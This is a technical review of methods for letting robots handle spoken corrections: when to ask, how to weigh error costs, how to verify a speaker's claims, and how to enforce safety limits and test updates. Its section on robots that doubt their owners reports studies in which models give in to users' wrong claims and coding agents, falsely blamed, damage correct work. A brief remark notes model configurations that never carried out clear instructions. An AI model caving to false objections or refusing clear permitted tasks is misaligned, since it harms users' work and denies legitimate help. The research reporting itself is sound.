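However, the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, in situations like the examples. It assumes that the text given to the model lists the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the plan, and that the person answers truthfully and accurately, so it does not cover grounding errors or mistaken speakers. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a robot could meet an 85% target while doing much worse on rare phrases such as "behind the vase".

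A real mobile robot in the kitchen finished 76% of its tasks with KnowNo and 51% without help. It fell short of 87% because of failures in carrying out the plans. In a multi-step food-sorting task, success rose from 38% to 74%, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials. The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a household robot should need to ask less often. But an owner who had to answer a question on nearly every trip would probably switch the feature off.

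### Questions about what a policy can do

KnowNo was built for instructions and assumes the robot can carry them out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends it to trained policies that may be unable to do what the person wants. In its system, UPS, a frozen policy proposes ten motions. A learned simulator predicts their outcomes, Gemini 3 Flash describes the outcomes in words, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores the descriptions along with "none of the above". Conformal prediction then produces the set of plausible options. If the set contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide the arm, and a small add-on network learns from that physical correction.

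In one example, the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten motions go to the right-hand hole. A model asked to choose directly tends to accept this, although the user may be left-handed. UPS first has the model list what the user might mean, then computes

P(option | sentence) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | sentence)

where the sum covers the possible meanings. The left-handed reading gives some probability to "none of the above", since no proposed motion would satisfy it.

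On a real arm, asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15% over a version without calibration, or about three more successes in 20 trials. In a cup-placing task, people guided the arm or answered questions for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when somebody watched and stepped in when they chose. The new step for corrections is distinguishing uncertainty about which hole the person means from an inability to reach it. Without that distinction, an owner could keep rephrasing a request that the robot can't carry out.

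Other recent systems improve the questions a robot asks. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) chooses questions that are easy to answer as well as informative, because a hard question can lead to a wrong or uncertain answer and then another question. If two vases differ in colour and by a centimetre in height, the robot should ask about the colour. The robot in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) moves its camera to gather new evidence before asking, which should also catch some grounding errors, such as mistaking a jug for a vase because it looks like one from one side.

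*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people in a block-building task rarely asked directly what an ambiguous phrase meant. In one case, a builder acted on the wrong reading of "the previous one", had to redo the work, and then asked "like that?" A language model given the same conversation immediately asked which of two things the speaker meant. Acting first is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, and a robot could do the same by starting a slow, reversible movement and letting the owner object.

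These methods don't detect every ambiguity in the table above. With KnowNo and UPS, the robot asks a question when the possible readings of a correction lead to different immediate actions. "This time" and "always" lead to the same immediate motion, so the set contains one option and the robot doesn't ask. To determine how long a correction lasts, a program would have to compare the updates it might store, or ask the user after the task.

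### What a question costs

A robot that asks too often wastes its owner's time, and one that asks too seldom acts on wrong readings. Conformal prediction controls how often the right option is in the set, but it ignores how bad each mistake would be. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sets the costs explicitly:

| Robot's response | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
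| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The program estimates the probability of each condition and picks the response with the lowest expected cost. If an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or ambiguous, the expected cost is 5(1 − p) for carrying it out and p for asking. The robot should therefore carry it out when p is above 5/6. If the instruction is instead either clear or unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19.

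An operator can change the costs without retraining anything. If acting on the wrong reading of "slower" loses only a few seconds, the operator might set its cost to 0.5, and the robot should then act whenever p is above 1/3. For many corrections to a moving arm, the robot should act on the more cautious reading immediately and ask about the details later, because a question takes several seconds and the arm may pass the vase within one second.

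The rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. CATWAY combines ten sampled answers from a language model with scores for ambiguity, impossibility and risk. When it used only the answers, they were often unanimous and did little to distinguish sure cases from doubtful ones. In this setup, two of six model configurations never carried out a clear instruction.

On household instructions, the full CATWAY system had an average cost of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in its tests. In two new robot settings, without refitting, its cost was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. Derner argues that a conformal guarantee wouldn't hold after such a change of setting. But CATWAY needs eleven model outputs per decision, and it was tested with small models on written instructions,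 not on corrections to a moving robot.

### Checking what the speaker claims

Asking the speaker to clarify doesn't help much when the speaker is wrong. An owner who wrongly believes the saltshaker is in the cabinet will sincerely answer yes to "do you mean the cabinet?" *Knowing When to Yield* presents GAVA, an October 2026 system that treats a correction as a hypothesis and can look for evidence before acting on it.

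GAVA first checks whether its observations support the claim, contradict it or leave it unknown. For an unknown claim with probability π of being true, it compares four expected costs:

- **Accept:** (1 − π) × the cost of accepting a false claim
- **Reject:** π × the cost of rejecting a true claim
- **Ask:** the cost of the question plus the expected cost of any error that remains after the answer
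- **Inspect:** the cost of looking + (1 − ρ) × the lowest of the other three, where ρ is the probability that looking settles the matter

In one example, the robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated speaker claims that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. With π = 0.5 and a cost of 1 for either error, accepting and rejecting the claim each have a cost of 0.5. Asking has a cost of 0.25 and inspecting has a cost of 0.10, so the robot goes to the cabinet. The closed door hides the contents, so the robot opens it. The cabinet contains only a glass bottle and a plate, so GAVA rejects the claim. It draws no conclusion about any other cabinet, because failing to see an object in one place doesn't show where it is.

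GAVA can also estimate π from how often objects appeared in each place in its training data:

π = (count in the claimed place + 1) / (count there + count in a rival place + 2)

With counts of 8 and 1, π is 0.82. Accepting the claim would give a loss of 0.18, which is still higher than the loss from looking. With counts of 30 and 0, π is 0.97 and GAVA accepts the claim without looking.

The researchers tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, with pairs of corrections that differed only in the location they claimed. One correction in each pair was true and the other false, so always accepting or always rejecting would be right half the time. GAVA got every decision right when it could inspect everything with little effort, but so did a rule that always inspected.

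In a more useful test, the simulated speakers sometimes answered wrongly or gave no usable answer. Each action had a cost of 1, each question 0.75, 1.75 or 3 depending on the scenario, and each wrong decision 6. Using the location counts instead of π = 0.5 reduced the average total cost by 0.42 in 340 scenarios and by 0.52 in another 308, or about half an action per correction. GAVA made four wrong decisions in each set. In the second set, a version that relied on the counts alone, without looking or asking, made 32. But GAVA wasn't clearly better than a version that had the same counts and could ask but not look, so it is still uncertain whether looking helps beyond asking a good question.

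The counts would probably help less with mistakes people actually make. A program chose the false locations from the places the robot could reach, and the counts alone were enough to identify the true location in 84% to 90% of pairs. But a person who misremembers where the saltshaker is will usually name somewhere saltshakers are often kept, so the counts would support the error.

GAVA also works only on text. The simulation gives it complete lists of what each container holds, the corrections follow templates, and simulated speakers answer its questions. The tests involved no camera, speech recognition, ambiguous phrases or physical robot. In a real kitchen, the saltshaker might be behind the plate, and if the camera missed it, the robot would reject a true correction.

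### Robots that doubt their owners

A robot that checks what people tell it may start resisting valid corrections. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, found this problem in vision-language models. Qwen2-VL-7B switched from a right answer to a user's wrong one 13% of the time. Training on examples of misleading users cut this to 0.55%, but mostly by teaching the model to keep its first answer, so its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 34% to 6%.

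A second training method had the model describe the image, judge whether the user's remark was misleading or helpful, and only then answer. The model accepted 29% of valid corrections and 3.5% of wrong ones, a much better balance, but answers took about three and a half times as long. In the same study, models gave in to users more readily about images than about equivalent text, and even more readily when the images were blurred. A robot that relies on a poor camera would probably have the same weakness.

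*Room to Reconsider* (2026) also found that time to reason matters. When models could reason before replying, even a challenge with no information helped them correct their own mistakes. With short replies, pushback was more likely to make them give in. There may not be time for a longer reply while an arm is moving, which is another reason to slow it down first.

Newer models are better at rejecting mistaken objections in text. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student wrongly objects to correct work on engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra still confirmed the work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. Models may still act on a false objection when they can change the work themselves. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed software agents for faults in finished work, and the agents damaged that work in 12.5% to 60% of runs, depending on the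 model. Some did so after finding the evidence that supported the work.

A rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any reversal cut the damage rate for two of these models from 42% to 13%. Applying it to every household correction would be a mistake, because a preference such as "I don't like it there" needs no evidence. The benchmark also contains only false accusations, so it can't measure how many valid ones the rule would block.

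The best reply to the objection is therefore to have the robot check factual claims, such as "The saltshaker is in the cabinet", because they can be false. With a wish, such as "Slow down near the vase", the robot only has to check that it has found the right vase. GAVA's separate costs help with factual claims. If someone says that a pan is hot, for example, an engineer can set the cost of rejecting a true warning at 5 and the cost of accepting a false one at 1. Even if the warning has only a 30% chance of being true, rejecting it has an expected cost of 1.5 and accepting it 0.7, so the robot keeps clear of the pan.

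Tone of voice is a poor substitute for such costs. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) found that more forceful disagreement made audio language models shift further towards both wrong and right answers. A shouted "stop!" should stop the arm at once because stopping usually does little harm, but shouting a claim about the saltshaker doesn't make it more likely to be true.

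## Checking that an update is safe and does what the speaker meant

A robot can understand a correction and still turn it into a bad update. For example, the rewritten code may set the right speed limit near the vase but drop an older limit. An engineer, the owner or a program acting for them therefore has to accept or reject every update that will last beyond the current motion. The procedure has four steps: preventing the correction from changing certain limits, previewing the change, replaying it on other motions, and confirming it with the speaker.

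### Limits that no sentence can loosen

Limits on collision, force and top speed belong in a safety filter, a separate program between the planner and the motors. Without one, "hurry up" could push the arm past a speed that is safe around people. The filter checks each action the planner proposes and replaces only those that would lead to a violation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one loop turns language into limits about once a second and another enforces them about 100 times a second without processing any words.

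Santos and colleagues let people add limits to a filter without weakening it. Their wheeled robot starts with a failure set built from a map of the walls and furniture. When someone says "Don't drive over the rug", the program locates the rug and computes

new failure set = old failure set ∪ area of the rug

The union keeps everything that was already forbidden, so even a badly misread sentence can't open a hole in a wall.

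A robot already heading for the rug may be unable to turn in time, so the filter has to act before the robot gets there. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that finds every state from which the robot would end up in the failure set whatever it did. The calculation assumes worst-case disturbances, such as tyres slipping towards the rug. The filter takes over from the planner when the robot reaches the edge of this larger set of states. After a new remark, the program starts from its previous solution, which is faster than starting afresh because one rug affects only part of the room.

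In two simulated homes and one real room with caution tape, this was the only method tested that both avoided the furniture and obeyed the spoken limit. A planner that was given the spoken limit but had no filter hit obstacles in two of the three scenes and drove over the rug in the third. The results show whether each method complied in each scene, but not how often it would. Complying also slowed the real robot, which took 26 seconds to reach its goal instead of 18.

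The union keeps all old limits, including mistaken ones. When the command included "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size. When it included "exercise station", the area was 4.04 times its true size and covered most of the room. Each spoken limit should have its own entry so that a person can delete it without changing the walls.

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, keep a list of this kind. GPT-4o turns each sentence into an entry with an object, a buffer distance and maximum speeds. The robot's safety margin is the smallest margin across all the limits, spoken and built-in, so a new entry can lower it but never raise it. The vase sentence fits as a strict limit, in metres and metres per second:

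margin = max(distance to vase − 0.3, 0.1 − speed)

The margin is positive if the robot is either more than 30 centimetres away or slower than 10 centimetres per second. (The published formula subtracts the buffer from both terms. With these numbers, no speed would then be slow enough, so anyone copying it should subtract the buffer from the distance only.)

GPT-4o produced correct entries in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8. In simulation, the robot obeyed sentences like "move slowly near the sofa" in 93% of 30 runs. The method has no formal guarantee, because the filter checks only a sample of possible motions over a short time ahead. Feng and colleagues also assume the robot can brake within a few steps. That is reasonable for a slow wheeled robot, but an arm carrying a cup of coffee may spill it by braking hard.

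They also tested the object detection of Santos and colleagues with their own filter. With this combination, the robot obeyed restrictions on areas such as rugs and a swimming pool in 70% of runs, compared with 100% with the newer system. In 45% of runs, the combination blocked so much floor that the robot ran out of time.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained one network to evaluate a robot arm's proposed actions from camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". In simulation, the network cut collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes in a pick-and-place task, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72% and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%. Performance in the pick-and-place task was even worse with unfamiliar objects. A learned filter may be worth adding to fixed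 limits, but these results rule out using it to replace them.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that when a trained policy drives the robot, a filter's interventions can push the policy into situations that its training data barely covered. Braking along the planned path avoids this, but it can't get the arm around an obstacle. The paper's remedy is to train the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task by different paths. Whatever the remedy, the later tests should run with the filter switched on.

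### Previewing the change

The reviewer should see the old and new motions together before the arm moves, as in OVITA. Maurya and colleagues report that people rated OVITA's explanations of the code 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand the change. But a language model writes these explanations, so they could describe what the code should do rather than what it does. The important numbers should therefore come from the planned motion itself.

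For the vase, a drawing of the old and new paths would show them overlapping, because only the speed has changed. A more useful preview would be: "Speed near the vase: from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s. Speed elsewhere: unchanged. Trip time: from 4 to 8 seconds." An owner who is happy with the lower speed near the vase may well object to the longer trip.

A trained policy may have no complete plan to display, but the robot can still show what it is about to do. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) gave a robot screen-based eyes that display a reflection of the object it is attending to. Thirty-three people watched it work and said "stop" when it made one of its deliberate mistakes. When it went for the wrong object, they stopped it after an average of 4.7 seconds with the reflections and 5.5 seconds without. This kind of preview can show that the robot has chosen the wrong vase, but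 not that it will move at the wrong speed.

### Replaying the update

One good pass by the vase is weak evidence, because many bad updates would also produce it. The replay needs three groups of motions.

| What to replay | Example for the vase sentence | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected motion | The same cup, path and vase | The arm still passes too fast |
| Motions that were fine | A trip with no vase; trips that depend on older corrections | The arm slows for no reason, or an older correction has stopped working |
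| Changed scenes | The vase moved or removed; a jug added; the tray further away | The slow zone stays behind, spreads to the jug or disappears |

The third group catches errors like the one in FLEX's coffee sequence, where a phone beside a laptop hid a missing feature. The second group catches damage, and Kwon and colleagues give the formula for weighing that damage against the benefit:

net gain = failure rate × recovery rate − success rate × breakage rate

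As an invented case, suppose a robot fails on 20 of 100 trips. An update rescues 14 of those 20, a recovery rate of 70%, but spoils 16 of the 80 trips that used to go well, a breakage rate of 20%:

0.20 × 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.14 − 0.16 = −0.02

Success falls from 80% to 78%. A test that replayed only the failures would have reported a rise to 94%.

The more often a robot already succeeds, the smaller the share of its successful motions an update can break without doing net harm. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time, an update that fixed every failure would still lower the success rate if it broke more than about 5.3% of the motions that used to succeed. Small tests can't rule that out. If ten previously successful motions all still succeed after the update, the true breakage rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Putting it below 5% takes 59 such motions in a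 row without a failure. A planner can easily run that many in simulation, but on a real arm they might take a day.

If a policy's actions are partly random, the reviewer should also rerun the old version from the same starting positions to see how often it recovers by chance. The formula gives equal weight to a cup delivered late and a broken vase, so the reviewer should list harmful failures separately and reject any update that adds one.

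A program can make some of the decisions about whether to accept an update. In Jeong and colleagues' system, the success rate in simulation was 70.9% when the robot always used the new wording and 76.0% when a calibrated threshold determined whether to use it. The program kept the original instruction in 58% of episodes, so a good check may often have to reject the new wording.

Judging the replays from camera images is harder. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven vision-language models 250 images in which the robot had broken a stated limit and 250 in which it hadn't. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate overall, caught only 56.4% of the violations. Another model caught 85.6%, but it also wrongly flagged most of the safe images. Newer models may do better, but measured distances and speeds are a safer basis for accepting an update.

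### Confirming it with the speaker

Replays can show that the arm slows near the vase, but not whether the owner wanted that on every trip. The robot should state the whole rule, including the parts it had to guess: "On every trip, I'll stay below 10 centimetres a second within 30 centimetres of the blue vase." The owner can then object to the speed, the distance, the vase or "every trip". If the robot only asks "Did I get that right?", the owner may say yes without thinking about any of these details.

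*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a loop in which the robot asks, interprets, confirms, acts and checks again. It also raises the question of whether an intervention was a one-time rescue or something to reuse. Only the speaker can answer that, and may find it easier to do so after the next trip than during the first.

Sometimes the right outcome is no update, so "leave it as it was" should be one of the choices. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report that in their earlier work people sometimes made unnecessary corrections when a robot appeared more competent. The speaker's satisfaction also can't replace the replays. In the BRIDGE study, older people rated washing corrections about as successful when the robot had ignored them as when it had followed them.

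### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | A bad update it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the robot finished the job | The cup arrives, but the arm raced past the vase |
| Error in the learned weights | How close the weights are to the person's true ones | A tiny error that changes which path the planner picks |
| Normalised reward | Where a motion falls between the worst and best possible | A poor motion that looks good beside a terrible one |
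| Distance to a reference trajectory | How far the path is from a chosen one | A move in the wrong direction |
| Human ratings | Whether people liked what they saw | A fault that appears only when the room changes |

Evaluations need to report both task success and a separate count of broken limits. The count is not enough on its own, because a robot that stands still breaks no limits. The wiping result above would look like modest progress from the collisions alone.

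Abi Nader and colleagues judged QuickLAP by the error in its learned weights. Measuring this error requires the true weights, so researchers have to simulate the person or tell participants what to want. Very different weights can produce the same motion, as in the vase calculation, and a tiny error can also change the motion. The earlier example had a careful trajectory (6 seconds, tilt 1) and a brisk one (4 seconds, tilt 4). With a weight of 1 on duration, the planner switches between them at a tilt weight of 2/3, so learning 0.66 instead of 0.67 changes the motion.

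Normalised reward judges the motion directly:

score = (reward − worst reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

The score still requires the true reward, and it depends heavily on how bad the worst motion is. If the best possible cost is 8 and the worst is 1,000, a motion with a cost of 60 scores 0.95, although its cost is more than seven times the best.

Maurya and colleagues point out a simpler flaw in measuring distance to a reference trajectory, which is that the measure ignores direction. If the reference path passes 30 centimetres from the vase, an update that moves the arm out to 40 centimetres gets the same score as one that moves it in to 20, even if the owner said "further away". The measure also penalises good paths that differ from the reference, and it ignores speed unless somebody includes it.

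Human ratings don't need a formula, but people may favour a result they helped to produce. OVITA's second raters avoided this problem, but they still judged each motion in only one scene, so ratings work best as a supplement to the replays.

### When the words arrive late

On the 4-second trip along the sideboard, the arm might pass the vase between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds after starting. If the owner begins speaking at 2.5 seconds, talks for 2 seconds and waits 3 more for the software, the update is ready at 7.5 seconds. By then the arm may be reaching for the next cup. A program that applies "slow down" to the current movement will slow that reach instead of the pass by the vase.

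People often take longer than this to react. In a laboratory packing task, *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) found that a system that relied on people to report errors detected them after an average of 6.7 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for a system that also monitored their faces and speech. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. The first visible reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after a recognisable error, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so a few very slow reactions probably account for much of that average.

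Pausing the robot gives the speaker time. *Mirror Eyes* uses a separate detector for words like "stop", and the robot puts down whatever it is holding before it halts. Putting the object down first is sensible with a full cup, but the arm keeps moving while it does so, so the robot still needs an ordinary emergency stop. Similarly, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* notes that a robot may have to move an unstable object to a safe position before asking a question, and then apply the answer to the state from which it resumes.

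Time-stamping links the words to the right part of the motion. *Yell At Your Robot* saves the 2 seconds before an intervention to allow for reaction time, which would just cover the pass by the vase in the example above. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) similarly uses the part of the motion before the person stopped the robot. But a fixed 2-second window would miss most of an 18-second delay. When a sentence names an object, searching the log for the last time the arm was near it would work better.

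The timing of a correction can also be evidence about what the person wants. Wang and colleagues found that knowing when people grabbed a robot arm helped a program guess the goal early in the correction, but added little about the exact limits of an acceptable position. They studied physical corrections, whereas spoken ones come after a longer and more variable delay.

Some corrections come too late for the robot to obey fully. Santos and colleagues gave their simulated robot the same spoken limit after 6, 9 and 12 seconds. The filter took 3 seconds to update, and when the limit came at 12 seconds, the robot could no longer avoid the forbidden area completely. The filter could only get it out as fast as possible.

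Late replies also confuse people. In *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), one participant complained that the robots answered after the conversation had moved on. People might think a late "Understood" refers to a newer remark that the robot hasn't processed yet, so the robot should repeat the correction it is confirming.

### What common study designs can't show

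Many tests use scripted sentences. Feng and colleagues gave every sentence in their simulations before the robot had moved, so the sentences were instructions rather than corrections. Such a test shows whether a system can enforce a clear limit, but not how often people state one. In the hallway study, people spoke to the robot after only 14% of its errors. They also talked to friends and passers-by, and some used languages other than English.

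When researchers write the corrections themselves, as Kwon and colleagues did, the results show what the method can do when experts use it, but not how often an ordinary owner would give up.

Experimenters often supply the target motion too, as in the FLEX and QuickLAP studies. Without a known target, they could hardly measure error in the weights. But supplying one removes a large part of the real problem, because an owner may not know what "slow enough" means until the arm has tried two or three speeds.

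Most studies also last only one session; each participant in *Mirror Eyes* took part for about 15 minutes. One session is too short to show whether a stored correction goes out of date, whether later updates undo earlier ones, or whether people stop reading previews after a week. Seven people came back to the coffee robot, one of them seven times, but the robot wasn't learning from anyone's reactions, so this longer study doesn't answer those questions either.
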